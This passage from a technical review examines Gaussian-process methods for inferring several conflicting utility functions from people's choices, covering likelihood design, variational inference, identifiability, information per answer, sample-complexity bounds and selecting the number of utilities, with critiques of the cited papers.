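When d = 1, the probability of keeping both is 1 − p₁ − (1 − p₁) = 0. So under a one-utility model of this kind, even one answer in which she keeps both is impossible, however large σ is.

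### Larger sets

When the person chooses from three or more options, the likelihood has to allow for every way that the options she kept could have made her reject the others. Let D(x, y) be the probability that x looks better than y on every component, as calculated above. For a person who follows the Pareto rule, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga multiply two kinds of factor:

- for each pair of kept options x and y, the probability that neither seems to dominate the other, 1 − D(x, y) − D(y, x);
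- for each rejected option v, the probability that at least one kept option seems to dominate it, 1 − ∏ (1 − D(x, v)), where the product runs over the kept options x.

Suppose the shop offers a, b and c, and σ = 1. The probability that neither option in a pair seems to dominate the other is 0.97 for a and c, 0.72 for a and b, and 0.72 for b and c. Keeping all three therefore has a likelihood of 0.97 × 0.72 × 0.72 = 0.50. If she keeps a and c but rejects b, the model can explain the rejection only as a mistake, in which a or c seemed to dominate b. Each does so with probability 0.06, so at least one does with probability 0.12, and the likelihood of this choice is 0.97 × 0.12 = 0.11.

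The tutorial and the December 2025 paper have another version of the factor for rejected options, meant for the best-on-some-component rule. For each rejected option v and each component i, it is

1 − ∏ Φ( (uᵢ(v) − uᵢ(x)) / (√2 σ) ),

where the product again runs over the kept options x. (The tutorial leaves out the √2 here.) This is the probability that v does not look better than all the kept options on component i. Laptop b is slower than a and heavier than c, so rejecting it is now easy to explain. The factor is 0.78 for each component, and the likelihood of keeping a and c and rejecting b rises from 0.11 to 0.97 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.59.

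However, this version is looser than the best-on-some-component rule it is meant for. The likelihood falls when a rejected option is best on some component, but not when a kept option is a compromise that is best on none. With no errors, the best-on-some-component rule selects {a, c} from the four laptops and the Pareto rule selects {a, b, c}. This version gives both selections a likelihood of 1. It also gives a likelihood of 1 to {a, c, d}, in which the buyer keeps d and rejects b, although b dominates d. An exact match to the rule would need another factor requiring each kept option to be best on some component. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe this version as more general, and say that it is less informative when the person follows the Pareto rule.

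As a result, the likelihoods of the different answers do not add up to 1. In the example with a, b and c, keeping all three has a likelihood of 0.50 under both versions. Under the looser version, {a, c} has a likelihood of 0.59, so these two answers total 1.09 before counting the other five. The Pareto version is much closer to a proper probability distribution. For three options, its total falls short of 1 only by the probability that her judgments form a cycle, which is less than 0.1% for these laptops and 3% for three laptops with identical scores.

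As a result, Bayes' rule will favor utility vectors for which the total is large, whatever the person chooses. The total also affects inferences about which rule she follows. In the tutorial's example from the previous section, two choices favored the best-on-some-component rule by a factor of about two. Rescaling the likelihoods of the seven possible answers to add up to 1 reduces that factor to about 1.3.

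The two versions are identical when the person keeps only one option, and for all choices from pairs. They differ when she keeps at least two options and rejects at least one. Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate the difference with simulated choices among cupcakes. The simulated person had two utilities that cross in the middle of the range and followed the best-on-some-component rule. The estimated utility curves crossed in the wrong place when the learner used the Pareto likelihood, and in the right place when it used the looser one.

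### The prior and the shape of the posterior

In the experiments by Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, the prior correlation between a component's values at two options x and x′ is

exp( −Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² / (2ℓⱼ²) ),

where j runs over the features of the options, such as processor speed and weight. Each lengthscale ℓⱼ controls how quickly utility can change with that feature. (The temperature example in the first section had one feature and a lengthscale of 2.) If the data lead to a very long lengthscale for some feature, then that feature hardly affects the component.

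The components are independent in the prior but become dependent once the learner sees some choices. If the person keeps both x and y, one component probably favors x and another probably favors y, so evidence about either component is also evidence about the other.

For one utility with probit errors, the skewed posterior has a known formula, and a computer can sample from it efficiently. With several utilities, the posterior no longer has this form and can have more than one peak. Suppose a person has two utilities and keeps both x and y ten times. Let σ = 1, and let the prior variance of each utility be 1, with no correlation between x and y. The posterior for the two gaps, u₁(x) − u₁(y) and u₂(x) − u₂(y), then has one peak near (2, −2) and another near (−2, 2). The peaks are mirror images because the learner cannot tell which utility is which. The posterior mean is halfway between them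 at (0, 0), where the two options would be equally good on both utilities. The density there is 1/29 of the density at the peaks.

The Laplace approximation, a common way to simplify a posterior, fits a Gaussian at the highest point, with its spread set by the curvature there. This works for one utility with probit errors because the log-likelihood curves downward in every direction, so the posterior has only one peak. That is no longer true when components are interchangeable. In the example, moving from (0, 0) toward (1, −1) raises the posterior density, while moving toward (1, 1) lowers it, so (0, 0) is a saddle point. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga call this the label switching problem and conclude that the Laplace approximation cannot be applied.

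That conclusion may be a little too strong. The posterior curves downward in every direction at each of its two peaks, so one could fit a Gaussian at either. But the usual algorithm isn't guaranteed to reach a peak, and the Gaussian would cover only one of the two ways to label the components.

### Variational inference

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use variational inference instead. They choose a family of Gaussian distributions and search it for the member q that maximises

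E_q[ log likelihood ] − KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term is the average log likelihood of the observed choices when the utilities are drawn from q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior. A good q therefore fits the choices while staying as close to the prior as it can. Maximising this expression is equivalent to minimising the divergence of q from the true posterior. The expression is also a lower bound on the log probability of the data, so maximising it can also tune the lengthscales and σ.

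The search starts from the most probable utilities and runs for 5,000 steps. To keep the search manageable, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga restrict the Gaussian to two parameters per option, one for the mean and one for the covariance. With one component and 200 options, this gives 400 parameters instead of the 20,300 in an unrestricted Gaussian. In the tutorial, Benavoli and Azzimonti add some parameters for the correlation between components. These are useful in the cupcake example, where the two utility curves sampled from the posterior vary but always cross near the middle, because the position of the crossing determines which cupcakes the person keeps.

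The symmetry also remains under variational inference, which settles on one labelling and leaves out the rest. This is harmless for prediction and makes the results easier to read. If all the components have the same kernel, the exact posterior gives them the same mean at every option, so a plot of two components' means would show only one curve.

Settling on one peak does more harm when the peaks are not mirror images. For example, the buyer's choices from pairs do not reveal which of laptops a, b and c is the compromise. Under a prior that treats the laptops alike, each has a 1/3 probability of being the compromise. A Gaussian fitted to one of the six possible arrangements (three compromises with two labellings each) would make the learner far too confident that one particular laptop is the compromise. The method's credible intervals would not show this error, because they describe only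 the spread around the chosen peak.

### Predicting a new choice

To predict what a person will choose from a new set, the learner first needs the utilities of the new options. Given the utilities of the old options, the Gaussian process prior makes those of the new ones jointly Gaussian. The approximate posterior for the old options is also Gaussian, so the two combine into a Gaussian for the new options. The learner draws many utility vectors from it, calculates the likelihood of each possible answer under every draw, and averages these likelihoods over the draws. A set of three options has seven possible answers, and a set of ten has 1,023.

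Averaging over the draws gives different predictions from using the best estimate alone. Suppose the learner's best estimate is that x beats y by one point on both components. If this were certain and σ = 1, the person would keep only x 58% of the time and keep both 36% of the time. Now suppose the learner's uncertainty about each gap is independent and has a standard deviation of one point. Then x looks better on a given component with probability Φ(1/√3) = 0.72 instead of 0.76. The probability of keeping only x falls to 52%, and the probability of keeping both rises to 40%. So a high predicted probability that she will keep both can reflect a real conflict between her utilities, her own errors, or the learner's ignorance. The draws help to distinguish these causes. Most draws will have gaps with opposite signs if the utilities conflict, but the draws will be spread over every combination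 of signs if the learner is ignorant of the gaps.

Most of the computation goes into the kernel matrices, which hold the prior covariances between all pairs of options. With t options in the data and d components, the computer has to store and invert d matrices, each with t rows and t columns. The time to invert a matrix grows with the cube of its size, so this step takes eight times as long if the number of options doubles, but only twice as long if the number of components does. Independent priors keep the matrices separate. If the prior linked the components, the computer might have to invert one matrix with dt rows and columns, which takes d² times as long as inverting d separate ones, or 25 times as long with five components.

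The likelihood also takes more computation as the sets grow, because it has a factor for each pair of kept options, and ten kept options make 45 pairs. For large datasets, Benavoli and Azzimonti suggest using a random sample of the choices, components and pairs at each step. Another standard technique is to represent the utilities through a small number of well-placed points.

### Tests on simulated choices

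The simplest test is to invent a utility vector, generate choices from it, and see whether the method recovers it. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga did this with u₁(x) = cos(2x) and u₂(x) = −sin(2x), using the Pareto rule to generate the choices. From the set {0, 0.5, 2.36}, the simulated person keeps 0 and 2.36. The utilities are about (1, 0) at 0, (0.54, −0.84) at 0.5 and (0, 1) at 2.36, so 0 dominates 0.5, but neither 0 nor 2.36 dominates the other.

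The experiment used 200 options drawn at random between −4.5 and 4.5. It had four datasets, one for each combination of 50 or 150 choice sets and three or five options per set. The learner was given the number of utilities, which was two. The estimated curves were closer to the true ones with 150 choice sets than with 50, and the credible intervals were narrower. The estimates were worse with five options per set than with three.

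Their explanation is that a larger set leaves more doubt about which kept option dominates each rejected one. In this example the utility vectors lie on a circle. If they are spread evenly around it, the person keeps an average of 1.8 options from a set of three and 2.3 from a set of five. A set of five therefore has more rejected options on average, but each tends to have more kept options that could dominate it.

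Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also calculated a score for how well the model would predict each choice after seeing all the others. They used it to select the number of utilities, but it also gives some idea of the effect of set size. The last column of the table gives their scores for two utilities as an average probability per choice (a geometric mean).

| Choice sets | Options per set | Possible answers | Average probability of the actual answer |
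|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 7 | 51% |
| 50 | 5 | 31 | 9% |
| 150 | 3 | 7 | 63% |
| 150 | 5 | 31 | 57% |

With 50 choice sets, the learner predicts answers far worse for sets of five than for sets of three. With 150, it does almost as well on sets of five, even though they have 31 possible answers and sets of three have only seven. Small sets are therefore not necessarily better. Larger sets seem to require more data before the learner can use them well, but each answer may then be more informative. Some of the difference could be luck, because there was only one dataset of each kind. The comparison also holds fixed the number of sets rather than the time a person would need to answer, and judging five options presumably takes longer than judging three.

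The example in the December 2025 paper works the same way, with 100 choices among 60 options between 1 and 9. One choice is from {2.8, 6.8}, where the utilities are (7.25, 1.79) and (9.47, 3.05), so the simulated person keeps only 6.8. Another is from {5.2, 6.8}. The utilities at 5.2 are (9.1, 8.88), so she keeps both. The likelihood allows no errors, so the first choice leaves only utility vectors for which 6.8 beats 2.8 on both components, and the second leaves only those for which neither option dominates the other. The only evidence that the method recovered the utilities is a single plot.

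These conditions are easy because the simulated people follow their rule exactly and each option has only one feature. The examples show that the method can find the right utilities when its assumptions hold, but they do not test how well it works when people make mistakes.

### Comparison with a neural network

Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier had already proposed a neural network in 2020 for learning several utilities from choices under the Pareto rule. As Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga describe it, the network takes an option's features and outputs d utilities. Training minimises a weighted sum of four penalties. Two apply when the utilities disagree with the observed choices, one discourages large parameters, and one keeps similar options close together. The result is a single utility vector without a posterior, so the learner gets no measure of its uncertainty.

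Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga repeated an experiment by Pfannschmidt and Hüllermeier on ten benchmark problems from multi-criteria optimisation. Each problem has several conflicting objectives (five in one family of problems), which served as the utilities. The choices were again simulated, with 40,960 choice sets of ten options each and six features per option. Both methods were given the correct number of utilities, and the experiment included the procedure that the network's designers use to tune its settings.

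Each method's score was the average of its accuracy on kept options and its accuracy on rejected options. A method that predicted that the person would keep every option would score 50%. Over five repetitions, with 10% of the data held out each time, the Gaussian process significantly outperformed the network.

The reason appears to be that the network often failed to find utilities that fitted even its training data. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga illustrate this with the 500 pairwise choices from the previous section, which they generated from a single utility. A network with one output learned it reasonably well. A network with two outputs, trained from two starting points, reached two solutions, neither of which was consistent with the choices. Other network sizes did not help. The Gaussian process avoids this problem because its search adjusts the utilities of the training options directly,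 whereas a network can change them only through parameters that affect many options at once.

This is a good reason to prefer the Gaussian process to that network, but it is weaker evidence against neural networks in general, because the failure was in optimisation and a different training method might avoid it. The researchers who ran the comparison also developed one of the two methods, which is normal in machine learning but tends to favour the newer method.

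### Tests on people's answers

Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga also used five datasets that they describe as real, but no person made the choices in them. For one dataset, which contains measurements of 3D-printed parts, they treated each part's roughness, tensile strength and elongation as its three utilities and then calculated which parts a person with those utilities would keep.

The tutorial includes some human choices. In one dataset, travelers between Montreal and Toronto chose among air, bus, car and train. Benavoli and Azzimonti analyzed 679 of these choices, all from people with the same income who were traveling to or from a large city. The model for choice sets predicted 90% of held-out choices correctly. But each traveler picked only one option, so the model needed only one utility, and it did no better than an ordinary model for pairwise preferences. These data therefore cannot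 show whether the method recovers several utilities from people's choices.

In an experiment that comes closer, Benavoli and Azzimonti showed a student three ellipses at a time from a set of 50 images and asked which ones the student preferred. They asked the student to judge the ellipses by two criteria, how close each was to a circle and how well its axes lined up with the horizontal and vertical. The student could select several ellipses if the criteria conflicted, and made 160 choices. Since they did not know which rule the student would follow, Benavoli and Azzimonti used the looser likelihood. The learner received only the 25-by-25-pixel images and the student's selections.

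On held-out choices, the model correctly predicted whether the student would keep or reject an ellipse 84% of the time. If the student always kept one ellipse out of three, a learner that picked one at random would classify about 56% of the ellipses correctly. Most of the model's errors involved ellipses that were nearly the same on both criteria. In one such set, the model predicted that the student would keep two ellipses, but the student kept only one of them. Benavoli and Azzimonti attribute many of these errors to the student, which they can do because they set the criteria themselves.

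The main limitation of the experiment is that the student was following instructions, so the two criteria were known in advance. A person choosing a laptop for herself might have more criteria, weigh them differently from one day to the next, or not follow either rule. The experiment also had only one participant, so it cannot show how much the accuracy would vary between people.

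## How does estimation error grow with the number of utilities?

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon expect an assistant to be more uncertain about a person with several utilities, because estimating a vector is "more complex" than estimating a single utility. Their off-switch paper makes the same claim but says "more difficult". Neither paper proves the claim or says how fast the error grows, and both simulate the assistant's decisions with a single utility. The claim is plausible, but the rate depends on which error one means, which options the learner asks about and how the utilities are related.

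### Three errors that behave differently

A learner can wrongly predict what a person will choose (prediction error), wrongly estimate one of her component utilities across the whole range of options (component error), or misjudge the gap uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(o) between two particular options (gap error). Component error is meaningful only after allowing for the relabelling and rescaling that cannot be detected from choices. Gap error matters most to an assistant deciding whether to replace o with x.

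The error in the estimated gap between two options' utilities can be much smaller than the error in either utility. Suppose the learner's estimates of u₁(x) and u₁(o) each have an error with a standard deviation of one point, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the options are similar. The error in the gap then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.45 points.

Gap error can also stay large when the learner predicts as well as possible. If σ is known, the frequencies of a person's answers about one pair determine the gaps on that pair, apart from the labels, when she has two utilities but not when she has three. Suppose x looks better than y on her three components with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If her errors are independent, she keeps only x 9% of the time, only y 4% of the time and both 87% of the time. Probabilities of 0.80, 0.77 and 0.15 lead to the same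 frequencies, so a learner can't tell the two sets apart however many times it asks about this pair. With σ = 1, x and y are equally good on one component under the first set, but differ by at least a point on all three under the second.

This is because there are more unknowns than equations. The frequencies of the three answers add up to one, so they give only two numbers, while there are d gaps to find. Adding options helps, because n options form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which give n(n − 1) numbers for only d(n − 1) gaps. The learner therefore needs at least d options, and possibly more, because having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution.

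### What one answer reveals

Suppose the person makes no errors and the learner picks two options, x and y, at random. Before seeing her answer, the learner considers each component equally likely to favor either option, independently of the others. All d components favor x with probability 2^(−d), and all favor y with the same probability. So one option dominates the other with probability 2^(1−d), and otherwise she keeps both.

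In information theory, an answer that had probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so a fair coin flip carries one bit. The table shows the average over her possible answers. The last column gives the smallest number of answers that could supply a given amount of information about every component, divided by the number needed for one utility.

| Utilities | One option dominates | Bits per answer | Bits per component | Answers needed, relative to one utility |
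|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.06 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.67 | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0.40 | 0.08 | 12.5 |

An answer carries more information with two utilities than with one, because there are three possible answers instead of two. It also tells the learner how many of the two utilities favor each option, though not which ones. If the person keeps both options, one utility must favor x and the other must favor y. With three utilities, keeping both no longer reveals whether one or two of them favor x. As the number of utilities rises further, she keeps both almost every time, so her answer is predictable and tells the learner little. Beyond three utilities, each extra one roughly doubles the number of answers needed.

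The last column is a lower bound because answers about different pairs partly repeat each other. If the person misjudges each component 10% of the time, the information per component falls to 0.53 bits with one utility, 0.35 with two, 0.16 with three and 0.04 with five.

Real components are rarely independent. If the gaps on two components are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.5, this probability is two thirds, so all three answers are equally likely and an answer carries log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the maximum for three possible answers. With ρ = −0.5, one option dominates a third of the time and an answer carries 1.25 bits. With ρ = −1, she always keeps both options, so the learner gains no information.

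When there are many utilities, positive correlation between them makes each answer much more informative. If every pair of components has a correlation of 0.5, one option dominates the other with probability 2/(d + 1). For five utilities this is one third, compared with one sixteenth without correlation, and an answer carries 1.25 bits instead of 0.40. There is also slightly less to learn, because the components resemble each other.

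The correlation depends on the options as well as the person. Laptops that range from cheap and bad to expensive and good will tend to be better or worse on everything at once. But a shop might stock only laptops that no other laptop dominates, since nobody would buy the rest. A buyer who follows the Pareto rule would then reveal nothing about her utilities by choosing there, however many she has.

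A learner can also look for pairs in which it expects one option to dominate, which makes the three answers closer to equally likely. If it could always find such pairs, each answer would provide up to 1.58 bits, and this lower bound would grow only in proportion to d. Larger sets also help. Under the Pareto rule and with independent components, a person keeps on average 2.9 options from a random set of ten if she has two utilities and 8.1 if she has five, so even with five she usually rejects at least one.

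### Why prediction can get easier

Prediction error does not necessarily rise as the answers become less informative. Suppose a learner ranks a random pair correctly on each component with probability 0.9, independently across components, and uses these rankings to predict the person's answer.

| Utilities | Correct on all pairs | Correct when one option dominates | Correct if it always predicts "both" |
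|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 91% | 66% | 88% |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 94% |

The learner estimates each component equally well in every row. With five utilities it predicts 95% of her answers, more than with one, but only because she nearly always keeps both options. A learner with no information about her could score 94%. When one option dominates, which is when an assistant could help her without any trade-off, the learner's accuracy falls steadily as the number of utilities grows.

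This is a reason to be careful when using overall accuracy to measure how well a method handles many utilities. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga avoided the worst of the problem in their comparison with a neural network by averaging the accuracy on kept options with the accuracy on rejected options.

### What theory says about one utility

Most results on how many comparisons a learner needs are about a single utility. They are still useful here because a learner estimating several utilities faces the same difficulties with each one.

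An error in estimating the gap between two options' utilities leads to a wrong ranking only when the error is larger than the gap. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) uses this fact to explain why the amount of data needed depends on how large the gaps are and how well the comparisons connect the options. For example, if people only compare laptops of the same brand, the learner has little evidence about how two brands compare.

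*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) turns the same fact into an inequality. For any threshold k, the share of pairs that the learner ranks correctly is at least

(share of pairs whose true gap is at least k) − (mean squared gap error) / k².

Suppose 95% of pairs have a gap of at least 0.5 and the mean squared gap error is 0.01. The learner then ranks at least 95% − 0.01/0.25 = 91% of pairs correctly. If the same numbers hold for each of five components, the learner could misrank a different 9% of pairs on each, so the inequality guarantees correct rankings on all five for only 55% of pairs. The maximum share of pairs with at least one misranking grows in proportion to the number of components, d, even though no single component is harder to estimate.

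Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, treat prediction and estimation as separate problems. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of m known features, with non-negative weights that add up to one. If the person makes no errors, a learner that sees random comparisons can bring its prediction error below ε with probability 1 − δ after a number of comparisons on the order of

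(m + log(1/δ)) / ε.

So doubling the number of features roughly doubles the data needed. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) gives a matching limit from below for linear models, which is that the number of samples cannot be smaller than the number of features. (It counts samples separately from the comparisons between them.)

Errors can make prediction much harder in the worst case, where the learner only sees pairs of nearly identical options. The person's answers are then almost coin flips, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows exponentially in 1/ε. This applies to any error distribution that is continuous at zero, including normal errors. Ge and colleagues also prove that a learner can predict efficiently if the options are spread out enough and the errors meet a condition that limits how often the answers are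 close to coin flips.

Estimating the weights is harder than predicting the person's choices. Ge and colleagues prove that, for many distributions of pairs, no reasonable number of random comparisons is enough to recover the weights, even if the person makes no errors. For example, suppose a buyer puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on lightness, and every pair in the data trades one point of speed for one point of lightness. Her answers show only whether w is above one half, so the learner can predict her answers to such questions perfectly but cannot tell whether w is 0.6 or 0.9.

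A learner that chooses its own questions can do much better. It can test whether w is above one half, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above one quarter or three quarters, halving the interval each time. Ten error-free answers narrow w to an interval of width 1/1,024. Ge and colleagues prove that the weights can be learned efficiently from well-chosen questions for any number of features, with or without errors in the answers.

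A person's errors can even help with estimation. Ge and colleagues cite a result by Zhu and others that random comparisons are enough to estimate the weights if the errors follow the Bradley–Terry model (a logistic version of the probit formula) and the options vary enough in every direction. This fits the earlier point that mistakes reveal distances, provided the learner knows how the errors are distributed.

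### What theory says about several utilities

With d linear utilities, the learner has to estimate d(m − 1) free weights instead of m − 1. The first table suggests that, for random pairs and independent components, the data needed grows faster than in proportion to d. We would expect proportional growth if each answer were as informative as it is with one utility.

Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, claim that proportional growth is correct. Their setting is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers rewards from behavior or preferences. Each course of action has a vector of d returns, one for each objective, and a person compares two courses of action at a time. They state that a learner can approximate the set of undominated returns to within ε after a number of comparisons on the order of

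d log(1/δ) / ε²,

and that no method can do better than d/ε². On this account, five utilities would take only two and a half times as much data as two.

However, their proof addresses an easier problem. It assumes that the vector of returns for each course of action is known, so only the person's weights on the d objectives have to be estimated. The person never keeps both options, because she always picks the one with the higher weighted sum, apart from random errors. This is the same as learning one linear utility with d known features, so the bound unsurprisingly resembles the one for m features. It does not measure how hard it is to learn the components themselves.

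The proof also has gaps. Cherukuri and Lala want to recover a whole cone of possible weights, and they say that covering it takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) directions. With ε = 0.1, that is 10 directions for two objectives and 10,000 for five. But they do not count any extra comparisons for the extra directions. Their model also assumes that every comparison comes from a single set of weights, so repeated estimates would all approach the same direction instead of covering the cone. Their formal guarantee can hold even then, because it requires every estimated direction to be close to some true one but does not require every true direction to have an estimate near it. One accurate direction is therefore enough to satisfy it.

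The dependence on ε does not follow from their argument either. They show that on the order of d/ε′² comparisons keep the average loss within ε′ of its true value. They then set ε′ to ε², which should give d/ε⁴, but they write d/ε². A more careful argument might recover the better rate, since 1/ε² is typical for estimating a fixed number of weights. It would also have to account for a constant that measures how sharply the loss curves around the true weights. If the differences between returns have a bounded length, they cannot vary a lot in all d directions, so this constant shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, and the bound does not show that dependence.

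The proof of the lower bound compares two people. The second person puts weights of cos ε and sin ε on the first two objectives, but a later step assumes that all her weights after the first are zero. One could probably repair the proof for comparisons drawn at random, but the result would still concern the weights, not the components.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) addresses how to recover a multi-dimensional reward from preferences, assuming that the utilities are linear in known features. Its error bound falls with more samples, and grows linearly in some of the quantities that describe the problem and polynomially in another, but not exponentially in any that it lists. Polynomial growth is slower than the doubling in the first table. The two results could both be right, because they rest on different assumptions. Another possible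 reason is that bounds like this one often contain constants that measure how informative the comparisons are, and these may also depend on the number of utilities.

*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) considers mixtures, in which each answer comes from one of several reward functions and the learner does not know which. In one simulation, with 250 sets of five random reward functions and six options per question, choosing questions for their expected information recovered the rewards far better than the alternatives did. A mixture is easier to learn than a utility vector in one respect, because every answer is decisive. A ranking of six options can carry up to log₂ 720 = 9.5 bits, while an answer about a random pair carries 0.40 bits when the person has five independent utilities. The results may therefore not carry over to a person who applies all five at once.

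These results don't establish a rate for the Gaussian process model, which has nonlinear utilities and lets the person keep both options. Its prior on smooth utilities should reduce the data needed, since each answer is also evidence about similar options.

### Choosing the number of utilities

So far we have assumed that d is known. In practice, the learner has to choose it from the data. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use forward selection, fitting a model with one utility, then a model with two, and so on, until a score stops improving.

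They reject two standard scores, AIC and BIC, which penalise a model for each parameter. Their model has a parameter for each utility of each option in the data, so the number of parameters grows with the dataset and the penalties lose their usual justification. Instead they use leave-one-out cross-validation. For each choice zₖ, this asks how probable the choice would be under a model that had seen all the others, which we can write as p(zₖ | z₋ₖ). The score is the sum of the logarithms,

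∑ₖ ln p(zₖ | z₋ₖ),

and higher is better. Fifty choices that each had a probability of one half would score 50 × ln 0.5 = −35.

Calculating this exactly would mean refitting the model for every choice. A shortcut is to fit it once to all the data, draw many utility vectors from the posterior and weight each draw by one over the probability it assigns to zₖ. Draws that fit zₖ well are too common in the full posterior, because the data used to fit it include zₖ, and the weights correct for that. If two draws assign zₖ probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.5, but the weighted average is 0.32.

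The weights can be unstable. A draw that gives the choice a probability of 0.001 gets a weight of 1,000 and may outweigh the rest. Vehtari and colleagues' Pareto smoothed importance sampling stabilizes the largest weights using a fitted Pareto distribution. The shortcut also assumes that the draws come from the true posterior, but Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga use draws from the variational approximation.

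They first tested the procedure on the four simulated datasets from cos(2x) and −sin(2x), where the true number of utilities is two.

| Utilities fitted | 50 sets of three | 50 sets of five | 150 sets of three | 150 sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −882 | −1,906 | −3,213 | −6,108 |
| 2 | −34 | −118 | −69 | −84 |
| 3 | −42 | −134 | −80 | −95 |
| 4 | −50 | −152 | −91 | −109 |

The score is highest at two in every column. They then applied it to pairwise choices from their five datasets of physical measurements, each with three outputs used as utilities. The AM dataset covers 3D-printed parts.

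| Dataset | One utility | Two utilities | Three utilities | Four utilities | Five utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | −16,335 | −186 | −152 | −160 | −170 |
| EDM | −5,646 | −138 | −136 | −158 | −173 |
| Jura | −11,182 | −254 | −194 | −207 | −223 |
| Slump | −10,754 | −211 | −179 | −199 | −234 |
| Vehicle | −12,692 | −272 | −174 | −179 | −205 |

The procedure again selects the true number, three, for every dataset. The scores come from one random split of each dataset, but Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga report that all five splits led to the same selection.

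The huge improvement from one utility to two is less impressive than it looks, because finding one case in the data where the person kept both options is enough to rule out a one-utility model. Such a case should make that model's score minus infinity, so the finite scores for one utility presumably reflect some numerical safeguard.

The comparison between two utilities and three is more informative. The third utility improves the score by 98 for Vehicle and 34 for AM, but by only 2 for EDM. A difference of 2 means that the held-out choices, taken together, are about seven times as probable under the three-utility model, which is not much for a whole dataset. The table has no standard errors. The five splits agree, which is reassuring, but they reuse the same measurements, so they are not independent tests.

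One possible explanation for the EDM result is that one of the three outputs rarely changes which option dominates. If it never did, the order dimension would be two, and no amount of pairwise data could lead the learner to infer three utilities.

### What happens when the number is wrong

In another simulation, Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga measured prediction accuracy. They generated pairwise choices from three random utilities using the Pareto rule, then fitted models with one to five utilities. Average accuracy over 20 runs rose until the model had three utilities and then stayed level. They conclude that extra utilities do not cause overfitting.

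That seems right for accuracy, but the leave-one-out scores in the tables get worse when there are too many utilities. Accuracy only records whether the most probable answer was correct, and a model with too many utilities can make the same predictions with less confidence. For example, if an extra utility lowers the predicted probability of the correct answer from 0.7 to 0.6, the accuracy does not change, but the score for that choice drops by ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15.

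A model with too many components can also get the gaps wrong. Suppose x beats y by one point on each of two components, with σ = 1, so that the person keeps x alone 58% of the time. If a model adds a third component that copies one of these, it also adds another chance for an error, so with three one-point gaps it would predict that she keeps x alone 44% of the time. To match the 58%, the model has to stretch all three gaps to 1.37 points or reduce σ. An assistant that used the stretched gaps would overestimate how much better x is.

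If the model has too few utilities, the learner has to explain some of the person's answers as mistakes. In the example of the six laptops that need three rankings, a model with two utilities would attribute errors to a person who never makes any.

The loss of accuracy may be small, though. Suppose the learner finds all but one of a person's d independent components and makes no other mistakes. It mispredicts her answer only when the components it found all rank a pair the same way and the missing one ranks it the opposite way. This happens for one pair in four when d = 3, one in 16 when d = 5 and one in 512 when d = 10. The missing component matters less for prediction as d grows, but the learner has still learned nothing about it.

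*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) found something similar for a person who consults her reward functions in order, moving to the next only when the options tie on the current one. The simulated person had ten reward functions, but the inferred model's error stopped falling once the model had seven. The later functions decide so few choices that a model can do without them. If options tied on each function half the time, the tenth would matter in one choice out of 512.

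A plateau in accuracy is therefore weak evidence about the components. It could begin at the true number of utilities, as it did in the simulation with three, or earlier, if the remaining ones rarely affect choices. Even a model with the right number can have the wrong components, because different rankings can lead to the same choices. Simulations can test for this, since the true utilities are known. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga plot the estimated curves against the true ones for two utilities, but for three and five they report results only for predictions.

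## What goes wrong when people must pick one option?

The methods described so far rely on answers in which a person keeps both options. Many studies instead use forced choices, where she must pick one. This makes no difference when one laptop dominates the other, because she would have picked it anyway. But when neither dominates, as with laptops a = (4, 1) and c = (1, 4), the data record only the one she picked, as if she had a single utility function that ranked it higher.

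What the learner infers then depends on how she decides. If she always gives speed and lightness equal weight, her choices are consistent, and the average of the two scores reproduces them all. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga point out that a one-utility model then works as well as theirs. The learner would predict her forced choices well but never find out that she has two utilities.

If a person with conflicting utilities decides differently on different days, her choices look inconsistent. A person who has one utility but cannot notice small differences can look inconsistent too. Suppose she would keep both options whenever they are less than a point apart. If she has to pick one and follows the probit formula with σ = 1, she picks the worse of two options half a point apart 36% of the time. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon attribute such errors to the forced choice, because she would have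 kept both options if allowed.

### A weight that changes with every choice

For a person with two utilities, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon derive the apparent noise from a simple model. When she must choose between x and y, she puts a weight w on the first utility and 1 − w on the second. Her only error is that she cannot hold the weight steady, so each choice uses a new w between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution. The distribution's mean t is the weight she aims for, and its strength s measures how closely she keeps to it.

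Write Δ1 = u1(x) − u1(y) and Δ2 = u2(x) − u2(y) for the gaps on the two components.

1. She picks x when wΔ1 + (1 − w)Δ2 is positive.
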